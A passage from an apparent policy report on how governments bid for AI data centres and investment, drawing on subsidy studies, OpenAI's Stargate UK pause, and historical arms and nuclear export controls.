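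The trade magazine *Site Selection* provided better comparisons, because it reported both the county a company chose for a large new plant and the one or two it narrowly rejected. BMW, for example, considered 250 sites for a factory in the early 1990s before narrowing the choice to Greenville-Spartanburg in South Carolina and Omaha in Nebraska. It took South Carolina's package, worth about $115 million, but it also wanted good transport links and an area with few unions and many other German companies.

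The study covered 47 plant openings and compared 47 winning counties with 73 losing ones. In the seven years before the openings, productivity at existing factories followed similar trends in both groups. Five years after the openings, existing factories in the winning counties were 12 per cent more productive than those in the losing ones. With the same workers, machines and materials, they produced $430 million more a year in the average county.

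This is the best evidence that winning a plant can be valuable, though it doesn't show that subsidies determined where the plants went. The gains varied widely, and some winning counties ended up worse off. Gains were largest in factories that shared workers or technology with the new plant. This suggests that data centres would bring smaller gains, because they employ few permanent staff for local companies to hire or learn from.

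Later evidence is less favourable. Slattery and Zidar (2020), in *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives*, studied 543 large subsidy deals from 2002 to 2017, worth $82 billion in total. The average deal gave a company about $160 million for some 1,500 promised jobs. They too compared winners with runners-up, and found that employment in the subsidised industry rose by 1,100 to 1,500 jobs more in the winning county, so the promised jobs largely arrived. But they found no strong evidence of more jobs in other industries, higher incomes or a larger share of residents in work.

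The two studies disagree mainly because they looked at different deals. Greenstone and colleagues selected plants by the size of the investment, while Slattery and Zidar selected deals by the size of the subsidy. When Slattery and Zidar applied their own method to the plants in the earlier research, they also found wider gains. A large investment may help its neighbours, but a large subsidy does not guarantee a large investment.

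Volkswagen's 2008 search for a factory site shows how hard it is for a government to judge what to pay. The company narrowed 400 metropolitan areas to Chattanooga, Tennessee, and Huntsville, Alabama, which are less than two hours' drive apart. Alabama offered at least $386 million. Tennessee won with $558 million, or $279,000 for each of 2,000 promised jobs. If the two sites were otherwise equally good for Volkswagen, Tennessee overpaid by up to $172 million, but only Volkswagen knew whether they were.

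Tennessee officials predicted that the factory would lead to 14,000 jobs in all. The county's transport manufacturing employment rose by about 2,750, but Slattery and Zidar could not detect a rise in total employment.

They also found signs that politics influences the bids. In years when a governor was running for re-election, states raised their spending on incentives by more than 20 per cent half the time, compared with a fifth of the time otherwise. Poorer counties also paid more. Those with average wages below $40,000 gave over $350,000 per job, while those with average wages above $100,000 gave less than $100,000. A poor county may gain more from each job, but it may also have to pay more to make up for what it lacks, as Kenya might have had to.

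### Tax exemptions for data centres

Data centres may respond to tax more than factories do. Most of the cost of a data centre is equipment that companies replace every few years, so a sales tax exemption is worth a lot to them. Virginia has more data centres than any other state. In 2019 the state legislature's auditors estimated that 90 per cent of the investment by companies using the sales tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. By 2023 the exemption was costing the state and its local governments more than $900 million a year.

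The 90 per cent estimate is far above Bartik's range, but both could be right. More than 30 American states exempt data centres from sales tax, so a state that ended its exemption alone would lose projects to a neighbour. The auditors' estimate does not measure how many data centres Virginia would lose if every state ended its exemption together. Virginia might keep most of them, because it has good fibre-optic connections and a large cluster of existing sites.

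These exemptions are also hard to budget for, because states usually grant them to any company that qualifies. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks and criticizes subsidies, reported in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing over $100 million a year. In less than two years, Texas had raised its estimate of the 2025 cost from $130 million to $1 billion.

### From American states to countries

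American states share a currency, a federal legal system and a national market. When two sites are as similar as Chattanooga and Huntsville, a moderate subsidy can decide between them. Countries differ more. If the company in the worked example earned 300 more in A instead of 30, B's offer of 80 would not change its choice, and A could ignore it.

The Carnegie estimates suggest that these differences are large for data centres. Typical American state incentives are worth about as much to a developer as opening seven months sooner. Bringing a data centre into use takes ten months longer in Britain than in the United States, so matching the American incentives would not make up for the delay.

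National governments can also offer things that no American state can, such as money from a sovereign wealth fund, an export licence or a change in national law. The American studies provide little evidence on whether these work. Bartik's percentages may also be too low for a country with few other attractions, since a company would have little reason to go there without a subsidy. And when chips and power are scarce, a developer may want sites in both countries, so one government can gain a site without the other losing one.

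Some direct evidence from Britain supports the main American finding. Slattery and Zidar cite research by Criscuolo and colleagues on a programme that gave companies grants at the government's discretion. The grants raised employment, but mostly in small companies. Larger ones took the money without changing what they did, which is discouraging for governments dealing with companies as large as Google or Microsoft.

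### Altman's remark about leaving Europe

Developers can also try to get a better deal by threatening to leave or to stop investing. In May 2023 the European Parliament was working on a draft of the EU's AI Act that would require makers of general-purpose models, among other things, to disclose copyrighted training material. In London that month, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't comply we will cease operating". Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, accused him of attempting blackmail. Two days after his remark, Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave.

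Altman's remark may have been an honest statement of a legal problem. A company that cannot comply with a law has to stop selling where the law applies, and Altman had mentioned technical limits on what OpenAI could do. But he made the remark while legislators were still negotiating, and it would have given them a reason to soften the draft if they had believed it.

EU lawmakers kept duties for general-purpose models in the final law, including a requirement to publish a summary of training material. The law does not treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, which was a concession OpenAI wanted. But OpenAI had been arguing for this privately to EU officials since 2022, according to documents that *Time* magazine published in June 2023. Other technology companies and several European governments also wanted lighter rules. Ordinary lobbying explains the concession at least as well as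 OpenAI's threat, which lasted two days.

### China as an argument for lighter rules

In March 2025, OpenAI responded to a White House request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In the company's submission, Lehane (2025) argued that burdensome US rules would help China win, but did not threaten to leave the country.

He made the argument about two kinds of law. The first was state regulation of AI, on which American legislators had already introduced 781 bills that year. Companies that voluntarily shared information with the federal government and let it test their models would get protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. This would take an act of Congress, a point conceded in a footnote.

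The second was copyright, where Lehane wanted the US government to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted work under *fair use*, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. If Chinese developers had unlimited data and American companies lost fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". He also asked the government to try to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms. He criticised the EU's copyright rules and a similar proposal that Britain was then considering.

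Lehane's argument is partly reasonable, because a law that a government can enforce only against its own companies puts them at a disadvantage, and Chinese developers may well ignore American copyright. But this shows only that the rules have a drawback. Lehane gave no estimate of how much state laws or copyright licences would slow American developers, or of what the public would lose without those rules. The same argument could be made against almost any rule, because nearly every rule imposes some burden that a foreign competitor might avoid.

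The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the industry has used the race with China this way for years. It says companies cited the race to oppose a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. It also says, citing a December 2024 Politico article, that OpenAI threatened to relocate if Washington did not give it enough support. This account is second-hand, and the threat would have been hard to carry out because OpenAI would still have needed American chips, and so American export licences, wherever it went.

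The results in Washington were mixed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump was more receptive and ordered federal lawyers that December to challenge state AI laws, but he could not repeal them himself. His administration had already gone further than OpenAI asked on chip exports by withdrawing the whole Diffusion Rule. Lehane had suggested removing the rule's national limits but keeping its three groups of countries. Many other companies had lobbied for the withdrawal, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence.

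### Stargate UK

Stargate UK is a better test of whether withholding investment changes the law, because OpenAI named the conditions it was waiting for. The project grew out of a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI and the British government signed in July 2025. They agreed to explore using AI in public services, work on security research and develop "sovereign" AI capability in Britain. OpenAI also said it would expand its British staff of about 100. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* describes the commitments as non-binding.

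In September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company. The project would run OpenAI's models in Britain for customers, such as public services and banks, that need their data to stay in the country. OpenAI would "explore" renting up to 8,000 Nvidia chips from Nscale in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. The only site named at first was Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, in one of the government's AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning and grid access.

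This was a small project by Abu Dhabi's standards. If 35,000 chips need about 100 megawatts, as in the first American approval for G42, then 8,000 would need about 23 megawatts and 31,000 about 89. The project was also tentative, as Computer Weekly found no construction at Cobalt Park and no planning applications for new data-centre capacity there.

#### The pause

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI said it was pausing Stargate UK. It would go ahead once regulation and energy prices made long-term investment workable, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI had not taken up the chips it had planned to rent. Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs* reports that OpenAI and Nscale were still in commercial talks.

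The complaint about energy is plausible. Industrial electricity costs more than four times as much in Britain as in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). If Carnegie's estimate for a doubling of the electricity price scales in proportion, paying four times the price would add about $1.3 billion to the lifetime cost of a 100-megawatt site. Britain would have to offer almost four times the typical American incentives to offset that alone.

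Getting connected to the grid is also slow. The Next Web reports that new connections take three to eight years, while a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build. Requests for connections rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, and data centres accounted for about 75 gigawatts of the total. These delays would have mattered more for the later phases of Stargate UK than for the first. Cobalt Park already had about 35 megawatts of data-centre capacity, which might have been enough for 8,000 chips if other customers were not using it.

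#### The copyright dispute

The complaint about regulation mainly concerned copyright. The British government had wanted to let developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Most respondents to its consultation rejected the idea, and musicians including Elton John and Dua Lipa campaigned against it. In March 2026 the government dropped the proposal without replacing it. OpenAI paused Stargate UK a few weeks later.

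The timing suggests a connection, but OpenAI had not liked the original proposal either. A year earlier, Lehane had told Washington that letting British copyright owners reserve their rights would create the same barriers as in the EU. OpenAI signed the memorandum and announced Stargate UK while that proposal was still the government's preferred option. The outlook for British copyright law therefore became only somewhat worse for OpenAI in March 2026.

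It is also unclear how much copyright law matters to a site for running models. The Next Web suggests that a British data centre could expose OpenAI to British law on training. But OpenAI trains its models mainly in the United States, and in November 2025 the High Court ruled in Getty Images v Stability AI that a model trained abroad was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. Getty was appealing, so the risk remained. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called it "laughable" to blame regulation, since other European countries have similar copyright problems. He thought energy prices and overstretched investment plans were more likely reasons.

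#### Was OpenAI saving money?

Bloomberg linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to rein in spending before selling its shares to the public. This has some support, because a month earlier OpenAI and Oracle had reportedly dropped plans to expand their flagship data centre in Abilene, Texas, partly over financing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. That decision could not have been due to Britain's electricity prices or copyright law.

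But cancelling the first phase would have saved little. At Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion per gigawatt, a 23-megawatt site would cost about $870 million to build and equip, but OpenAI planned only to rent it. The rent would probably have been a few hundred million dollars a year, less than 1 per cent of the $45 billion in cash OpenAI expected to burn in 2026. The larger version would have cost about four times as much. Investors may also dislike open-ended commitments, even small ones.

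Bill McCluggage, a former senior technology official in the British government, offered a third explanation. He told Computer Weekly that OpenAI was probably being cautious before its share sale but may also have wanted to press the government for clearer support. OpenAI could save some money and still hope that its public list of conditions would influence ministers.

The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI had become more careful with money and that expensive electricity made Britain an easy place to cut spending. Copyright was probably a real complaint but a minor cause. ITPro reports that OpenAI kept its commitments under the memorandum and its plan to make London its largest research centre outside the United States. This fits the explanation, because researchers need much less electricity than data centres do.

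#### What happened afterwards

By late November 2026 there were no reports that Stargate UK had resumed, and there is no evidence that OpenAI won a change in British law by pausing it. The government called the decision disappointing and said it was still talking to the company. It does plan to reduce energy costs in the growth zones from 2027, but Verdict was already reporting that plan when OpenAI announced the pause.

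OpenAI has since postponed its share sale until at least 2027, which removed one obstacle to restarting the project. But the company still needed to economise because it raised less money than it wanted in the autumn.

Electricity delays have also affected another British project. In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from Nscale's planned data centre in Loughton, Essex, where it was to be the main tenant, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) attributes the decision to the wait for power, which *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reports could last years. Microsoft is much richer than OpenAI and was not preparing to go public, so its withdrawal makes it more likely that the grid is a serious obstacle for anyone building in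 Britain.

If the pause was partly a threat, it was a weak one. Britain stood to lose a small data centre that nobody had started building. Changing copyright law to get it back would have brought ministers into conflict with the creative industries, which contribute more than £120 billion a year to the British economy. Cheaper electricity and faster grid connections would be a more sensible response, because they would help many other companies and the government already wanted them.

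### When moving gets a company out of a rule

*Regulatory arbitrage* usually means exploiting differences between countries' laws, for example by moving an activity to wherever the rules are lightest. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI instead used the term for the advantage that Chinese developers gain when American states pass laws that are hard to enforce against them, which doesn't require any company to move.

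Lancieri (2025) argued in *AI regulation* that competition over AI forces governments to choose between two risks. Companies will exploit gaps that governments leave between their laws, but if each government closes the gaps by insisting on its own rules, companies may have to build a different product for every market.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the process as a series of moves. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or extend its law to conduct abroad that affects people at home. Companies can then comply or leave the market. They are more likely to comply from the start if they expect the government to respond to evasion.

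Rules are easiest to avoid when they depend on where a company does something. A tax on data centres applies only to data centres in the country, and British copyright law generally covers copying done in Britain, so a developer can avoid both by building and training elsewhere. A rule about what a company may sell to a country's residents is much harder to avoid, because it applies wherever the company has its headquarters or chips. The company can avoid it only by giving up its customers in that country.

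Suppose a developer earns 100 a year in a market and complying with a new law there would cost 15. A threat to leave is not believable, because leaving would cost the developer 85 more than complying. The threat becomes believable only if compliance would cost more than 100, perhaps because the law would force the developer to change the model it sells everywhere. Delaying one new product might cost only 5, so a threat to delay is more realistic. Companies seem to behave this way in Europe. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld some AI products there, citing legal uncertainty, but neither has left.

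OpenAI had a similar dispute just before Altman's remark in London. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. The changes were modest, but OpenAI made them to regain access to a single national market where it had no data centre.

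The EU has used the same principle for copyright. Under the AI Act, a developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for respecting copyright owners' opt-outs, and the EU's position is that this applies even if the developer trained the model elsewhere. The rule's effect depends on whether the EU enforces it. Britain could pass a similar rule, and OpenAI could not avoid it by withholding investment from Cobalt Park.

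In what is known as the *Brussels effect*, a rule in one large market spreads to others because companies find it cheaper to make a single product. Apple, for example, adopted USB-C charging ports worldwide after the EU required them. Lancieri and colleagues doubt this will happen widely with AI, because governments see the technology as a matter of national security and want their own rules. They also worry that if countries do adopt similar laws, it may be because companies have persuaded all of them to regulate lightly.

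Control over market access gives the EU more power than it would give Kenya, because a developer loses much less by leaving a small or poor market. It works badly against developers that publish their models' weights. A Chinese developer that gives its model away may have no European sales to lose, and Europeans who have already downloaded the model can keep using it after the developer leaves.

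## How states responded to arms makers and nuclear suppliers

Other bidders can undercut a government that bargains alone, so governments have sometimes tried to restrain the sellers. They tried this with the arms trade between the world wars and with nuclear technology in the 1970s, both times after sales to one state had frightened others. The arms rules came slowly and stopped few sales. The nuclear rules came within four years of the event that prompted them and were more effective, though they left large gaps.

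### Nordenfelt's submarines

In 1885 Thorsten Nordenfelt, a Swedish arms manufacturer, built a steam-powered submarine designed by an English engineer, George William Garrett. Nordenfelt invited 39 countries to watch a trial at Landskrona, in Sweden. During the trial, the temperature inside reached about 40°C, the boiler gave off carbon monoxide and the boat did not stay level. The Ottoman observer, Major Halil Efendi, reported that it was slow and would be of little use without improvements, according to Mercan's *Osmanlı Bahriyesi’nde İlk Denizaltılar*, which is based on Ottoman archives.

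Greece bought the boat anyway in 1886, for £9,000. The Ottoman Empire, its rival in the Aegean, ordered two larger ones the same year at £11,000 each. Russia then sought a fourth, more advanced boat, which ran aground off Denmark on its way there and was never delivered. If the Greek sale caused the Ottoman order, it brought Nordenfelt another £22,000, more than twice what Greece had paid. Nordenfelt made money by selling to each rival, whereas the seller in the auction model described earlier earns most by threatening a sale and then selling to nobody.

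Smithsonian Magazine's *The Mysterious Mr. Zedzed* supports only part of the popular story that Nordenfelt's agent, Basil Zaharoff, arranged all this by warning each government about the last buyer. Some accusers have him selling submarines to Greece when he was demonstrably in the United States. He returned to Greece and the Ottoman Empire after a bigamy scandal in late 1885 and certainly promoted Nordenfelt's submarines in the years that followed. He could therefore have worked on the Ottoman order, and perhaps on the Greek one if it came late enough. His own account is lost because he burned 58 years of diaries in 1927.

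Later writers have added to the legend. According to TheCollector's *Basil Zaharoff*, he sold Russia two submarines for its Black Sea Fleet. Even careful accounts differ on how many boats the company sold.

| Buyer | What the record supports | What is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | One boat, bought in 1886 for £9,000 | That Zaharoff arranged the sale |
| Ottoman Empire | Two boats, ordered in 1886 for £22,000 in total | That fear of the Greek boat was the main reason |
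| Russia | One boat, wrecked on the way | That two boats joined the Black Sea Fleet |

Mercan thinks the Greek purchase alone does not explain the Ottoman one. Russian torpedo boats had badly hurt the Ottoman navy in the war of 1877–78, and a nearly bankrupt empire wanted cheap weapons to defend its ports and straits. Still, the Greek boat seemed formidable. Ottoman officials could not find out how its trials had gone, and they heard rumours that Greece would use it to sink transport ships and then move against Istanbul. In fact it could stay underwater for five minutes at most. The Greek navy never used it after the acceptance tests and scrapped it in 1901, according to Grace's Guide.

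The Ottoman boats were not much better. Nordenfelt had guaranteed an underwater speed of at least five knots, but they reached only three. In February 1888 Garrett, who had been working for both rivals, wrote to the Ottoman navy minister that middlemen had misled the sultan about what the submarines could do. The navy accepted them a month later and soon left them to rot. Aytan (2023) argues that they nevertheless deterred Russia and Greece. That is possible, since foreign governments would have found the Ottoman boats as hard to judge as the Ottomans had found the Greek one.

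### The arms inquiry and export licences

Zaharoff's later work for Vickers, a British arms company, is better documented. In 1912 he helped pass 100,000 roubles to officers in Russia's naval ministry so that they would steer contracts to a shipbuilder in which Vickers had an interest. Governments also used his services. According to The National Archives' *Dodgy dealings with the ‘merchant of death’*, the British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, agreed in December 1915 to fund Zaharoff's plan to bring Greece into the First World War by buying newspapers and 45 members of its parliament. The plan failed, but a government that relied on an arms dealer for secret work had little reason to regulate him strictly.

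After the First World War, governments tried to control the arms trade together. In 1925 a League of Nations conference in Geneva drew up a convention under which states would license arms exports and publish figures on them. It never came into force because too few states ratified it. Countries without arms industries complained that the figures would reveal all the weapons they bought, but not the weapons that producing countries made for themselves. Producing countries were reluctant to accept limits that their competitors might not.

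The US Senate set up its own inquiry in April 1934 under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota. The Nye Committee held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Its *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) noted that many of the largest military suppliers, including General Electric and General Motors, mainly made civilian goods.

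The Nye Committee's strongest finding was that almost all the American munitions companies it investigated had at times used favours and commissions that in effect bribed foreign officials or their friends. It quoted a euphemism for this, "doing the needful", which Zaharoff had also used in his memos.

The committee had less success with the popular theory that arms makers had drawn the United States into the First World War. It showed that they had made large profits but found little support for a conspiracy. The profits gave companies a motive to want war, but the senators would have needed evidence that companies had changed the decision to fight. The senators accepted that arms makers had not started wars by themselves, but argued that it was dangerous to leave them free to frighten governments into arming.

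They also disagreed about the remedy. Four of the seven wanted to nationalise the industry and three wanted stricter supervision, according to Papers Past's *Munition Makers*. Later in 1936, a British royal commission unanimously recommended more state control.

By then, Congress had chosen to license the arms trade. Correspondence listed in the U.S. State Department's *Cooperation with the Senate Committee Investigating the Munitions Industry* shows that the committee's chairman and the department were discussing legislation by February 1935. The Neutrality Act of that August (U.S. Congress, 1935) set up a National Munitions Control Board. Companies that made or traded in arms had to pay $500 to register for five years, obtain a licence for each export or import, and keep records for the board to inspect.

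The Act also banned arms exports to countries at war. Franklin Roosevelt signed it reluctantly because it severely restricted his authority over foreign policy, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Neutrality Acts of the 1930s*. His officials had wanted him to be able to choose which countries to embargo. Congress lifted the ban in November 1939 so that Britain and France could buy American weapons, because a rule that treated attackers and victims alike had become hard to defend.

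Licensing has lasted much longer, and American arms exporters still have to register and apply for licences. In 1935, though, it was mainly a way to keep track of the trade, because officials had to approve a registered company's export unless it broke the embargo, another law or a treaty. The Act also did little about bribery, the committee's best-documented complaint, and Congress did not make it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials until 1977.

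### Why nuclear suppliers offered more than reactors

By the 1970s governments were closely involved in selling nuclear technology. They worried less about power reactors than about two kinds of plant that make or recover nuclear fuel. An *enrichment* plant raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, but similar equipment can enrich it to the roughly 90 per cent suited to a bomb. A *reprocessing* plant extracts plutonium from used fuel, and a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb.

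American companies dominated reactor exports, but the US government was unwilling to let them sell enrichment or reprocessing plants. West German and French companies could win orders by offering those plants.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two suppliers compete for a reactor order worth 100 to the winner. If their offers are equal, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one adds an enrichment plant, its chance rises to 80 per cent. Each supplier's country also suffers a security loss of 10 if the buyer gets the plant.

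| | B offers reactors only | B adds the plant |
|---|---|---|
| **A offers reactors only** | 50, 50 | 12, 72 |
| **A adds the plant** | 72, 12 | 40, 40 |

The sellers face another prisoner's dilemma. Both add the plant and get 40, although each would have got 50 if neither had. This explains why competing suppliers might welcome an agreement that restricts them.

#### West Germany and Brazil

The largest of these packages was West Germany's agreement with Brazil, signed on 27 June 1975. It covered eight reactors over 15 years, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and training, for about 12 billion Deutschmarks. Bandarra (2021), in *From Bonn with love*, used German and Brazilian archives to identify three mainly domestic motives on the West German side. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's government wanted to strengthen its coalition, win a larger share of the nuclear market and make the jet nozzle,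 a home-grown enrichment method, viable. This method separates lighter from heavier uranium by forcing gas around a tight curve at high speed.

The state helped make the offer attractive. Gall (1976) reported that a West German development bank would finance half the debt for two of the power plants at 7.25 per cent. In return, Brazil's state nuclear company would pay to develop the jet nozzle, which was still experimental.

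Brazil wanted the enrichment plant and did not merely accept it as a seller's inducement. In August 1974, the head of Brazil's National Security Council secretariat set out a decision to acquire every stage of fuel production with West German help (Abreu 1974). Brazil had come to see the United States as an unreliable source of fuel, according to the Wilson Center. Brazil's case is a precedent for Washington's present argument that refusing a partner sends it to another supplier. But Brazil turned to an American ally, which Washington could at least try to persuade.

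The United States objected to West Germany's nuclear deal with Brazil before it was signed. In March 1975 Fred Iklé, the head of the American arms control agency, told the West German ambassador that reprocessing made no economic sense for countries like Brazil. He said the United States had more than fifty reactors and no reprocessing plant in operation, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*. President Jimmy Carter pressed harder from 1977, but a CIA report found both governments still committed to the deal. They were also planning joint research on thorium, another nuclear fuel, which undercut an American offer of similar research in place of a reprocessing plant.

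Britain and the Netherlands had more influence. They owned the enrichment consortium Urenco together with West Germany, which needed their consent to export Urenco's centrifuges. West Germany and Brazil both preferred centrifuges to the jet-nozzle process, but Britain and the Netherlands vetoed the export, so Brazil got the weaker technology.

Only one of the eight reactors promised in the deal has entered service, and the jet nozzle method was never used commercially. Brazil's navy secretly developed its own centrifuges instead. West Germany signed a similar agreement with Iran in July 1976, according to the Wilson Center's *West Germany's Secret Nuclear Assistance to Iran*, but the Iranian revolution came before it was fulfilled.

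#### France and Pakistan

France's contract with Pakistan covered only the more alarming technology. In 1974 a French engineering company agreed to help Pakistan build a reprocessing plant at Chashma, in Punjab. With one small power reactor, Pakistan had no obvious commercial need for the plant. The two governments agreed to international inspections in 1976, but these did not satisfy Washington. It put pressure on Paris and offered Pakistan combat aircraft in exchange for giving up the plant.

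France announced in December 1976 that it would sign no new contracts to export reprocessing plants. It withdrew from the Chashma project in 1978, after Pakistan rejected a modified design that would not have produced pure plutonium. By then French engineers had handed over most of the drawings. The pressure on France closed one route to a bomb, but Pakistan was already working on another, uranium enrichment. It used centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had taken from a Urenco contractor in the Netherlands.

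### From India's test to the London guidelines

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test showed that a buyer could use civilian help to build a weapon despite its assurances to the seller.

Some coordination already existed. Fifteen supplier states had been meeting in Vienna since 1971 to agree which exports would require inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But France had not joined the treaty and stood outside this group. In 1975 the United States therefore brought France, West Germany, Britain, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union together in London. This was the start of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. More suppliers joined, and in 1978 the group published guidelines for exports of listed nuclear goods. A supplier was to require that:

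1. the buyer's government promised not to use them for an explosive;
2. international inspectors could check how the buyer used them;
3. the buyer protected them against theft and sabotage;
4. the buyer asked the supplier before re-exporting sensitive items;
5. the same terms covered similar enrichment or reprocessing plants that the buyer built later with the supplier's technology.

The guidelines removed some of the temptation in the example above, because a supplier could no longer win an order by asking for fewer inspections. But they called only for "restraint" on enrichment and reprocessing. West Germany had said in 1977 that it would stop exporting reprocessing plants, but it kept its agreement with Brazil. The guidelines were voluntary, and the group had no power to punish a member.

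The United States went further alone with its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which barred major American nuclear exports to any country without nuclear weapons unless it accepted inspections at all its nuclear sites, including those it had built itself. The other suppliers did not adopt this as a common condition until 1992, so for 14 years a buyer could look for easier terms elsewhere.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had built a secret weapons programme with the help of ordinary industrial equipment from Western companies. The discovery persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had not met formally since the 1970s, to add controls on *dual-use* goods, those with both civilian and military uses.

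Later breaches came from inside and outside the group. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through private middlemen and workshops in several countries. China joined the group in 2004 and then supplied more reactors to Pakistan. It claimed that it had promised them before joining, which other members disputed. In 2008, at U.S. urging, the group exempted India from the 1992 condition, even though the group had been formed in response to India's nuclear test. Supporters argued that the exemption would bring more Indian reactors under inspection. It also opened a large market to the suppliers that had to approve it.

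The best evidence that the guidelines worked is that open sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries without them almost stopped after the 1970s. A slump in reactor orders also contributed, because it left suppliers with fewer customers to attract.

### How AI differs

AI combines chips, which are physical and hard to copy, with model weights, which are digital and easy to copy, so the table lists them separately.

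| | Arms before 1939 | Nuclear plants in the 1970s | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of a transfer | Ships are visible; their quality may not be | Plants are large; drawings are easy to hide | Large clusters are visible; remote use is not | Almost none |
| Copying | Takes an arms industry | Takes years, even with designs | Extremely difficult | Takes hours |
| Suppliers | Many | A small group of states | Very few at the leading edge | Few at the frontier; many of weaker open models |
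| Seller | Mostly private | Companies with strong state backing | Private, under export controls | Private, with fewer controls |

Chips suit a suppliers' agreement better than model weights do, because an exporting government can count large shipments and stop the next one. The buyer will also need replacements within a few years, which gives the supplier leverage that Nordenfelt lacked once he had delivered a submarine. Weights are more like the Chashma drawings or the stolen centrifuge designs, because a developer cannot get them back by cancelling the rest of the contract. It has to settle the conditions before sending them abroad.

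A government or developer could borrow the fifth nuclear condition and require customers to apply a model's original safeguards to any version they adapt from it. This contract term would bind customers, but not thieves or people who use an open model whose licence has no such condition.

The number of suppliers matters in both cases, but a London-style group for chips would need different members from one for models. The United States and a few allies control most of the technology for making the best chips. The Netherlands is again important because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. An agreement on models would have to include China, whose developers already publish capable ones. The London meetings included the Soviet Union, so rivalry does not rule this out. But both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and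 it is less clear that Washington and Beijing agree on which AI capabilities to keep from other countries.

The Brazilian deal shows that licensing by a private seller's home government can fail as a restraint. The West German government was helping to make the sale, and the effective restraint came from the British and Dutch veto. Washington now both licenses AI chips and promotes AI exports, so its licensing will block deals it dislikes but won't stop a developer from making a deal that Washington is too eager for.

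The registration rule of 1935 would be the easiest to adapt because one government could introduce it alone, without China's consent. If American companies had to register large foreign compute deals, including side agreements with state investors, officials could compare the terms that each host had received. Publishing a summary would let outsiders check some of the claims about the Gulf deals. The rule would work even if the government rarely refused a licence.

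These are analogies, and there is much less evidence that the earlier rules directly shaped AI policy. The Commerce Department, which licenses AI chips, also applies the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls on dual-use goods. The chip and nuclear rules therefore share an agency and part of a legal framework, but that does not mean officials copied the nuclear rules. The Neutrality Act's licensing continues in a separate system for weapons, and the Nye Committee has no documented influence on AI policy.

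Nuclear history has more clearly influenced developers' proposals. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They proposed inspecting developers' work, while the nuclear suppliers' guidelines restricted sales. By Hedley's recollection, supporters of OpenAI's 2017 countries plan believed the same approach had worked for nuclear weapons. If they did, the 1970s are a poor example, because competition among nuclear suppliers alarmed governments so much that rivals on both sides of the Cold War agreed to limit it.

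## How states responded to bidding over oil, exports and investment

Nuclear suppliers restrained themselves because a careless sale could help create another nuclear power. Governments that compete over oil, exports or factories mostly risk money and authority over companies, but they have tried to limit this competition too. Their rules on export loans and on subsidies inside the European Union have lasted for decades, while a truce between Kansas and Missouri lasted six years.

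### Why a company's bargain gets worse after it invests

The term *obsolescing bargain*, which the World Bank applies to data centres, comes from Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), he described how host governments gain power over the companies that extract their oil and minerals.

Before it invests, an oil company can choose among several countries and has skills that the host country lacks, so the government offers it good terms. Once it has drilled wells and laid pipelines, it cannot take them away. If the field is very profitable, the public sees large sums going abroad and the original terms start to look too generous. Meanwhile, local people learn the business, so the government needs the company less. The government then raises taxes, demands part ownership or takes over the field.

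Suppose an oilfield costs 100 to develop and then earns 30 a year. The company needs 15 a year to justify the cost, so a government that wants the investment can take at most 15. Once the company has spent the 100, it will keep pumping for any income above zero, because closing the field would not recover the money. The government can then take almost all of the 30.

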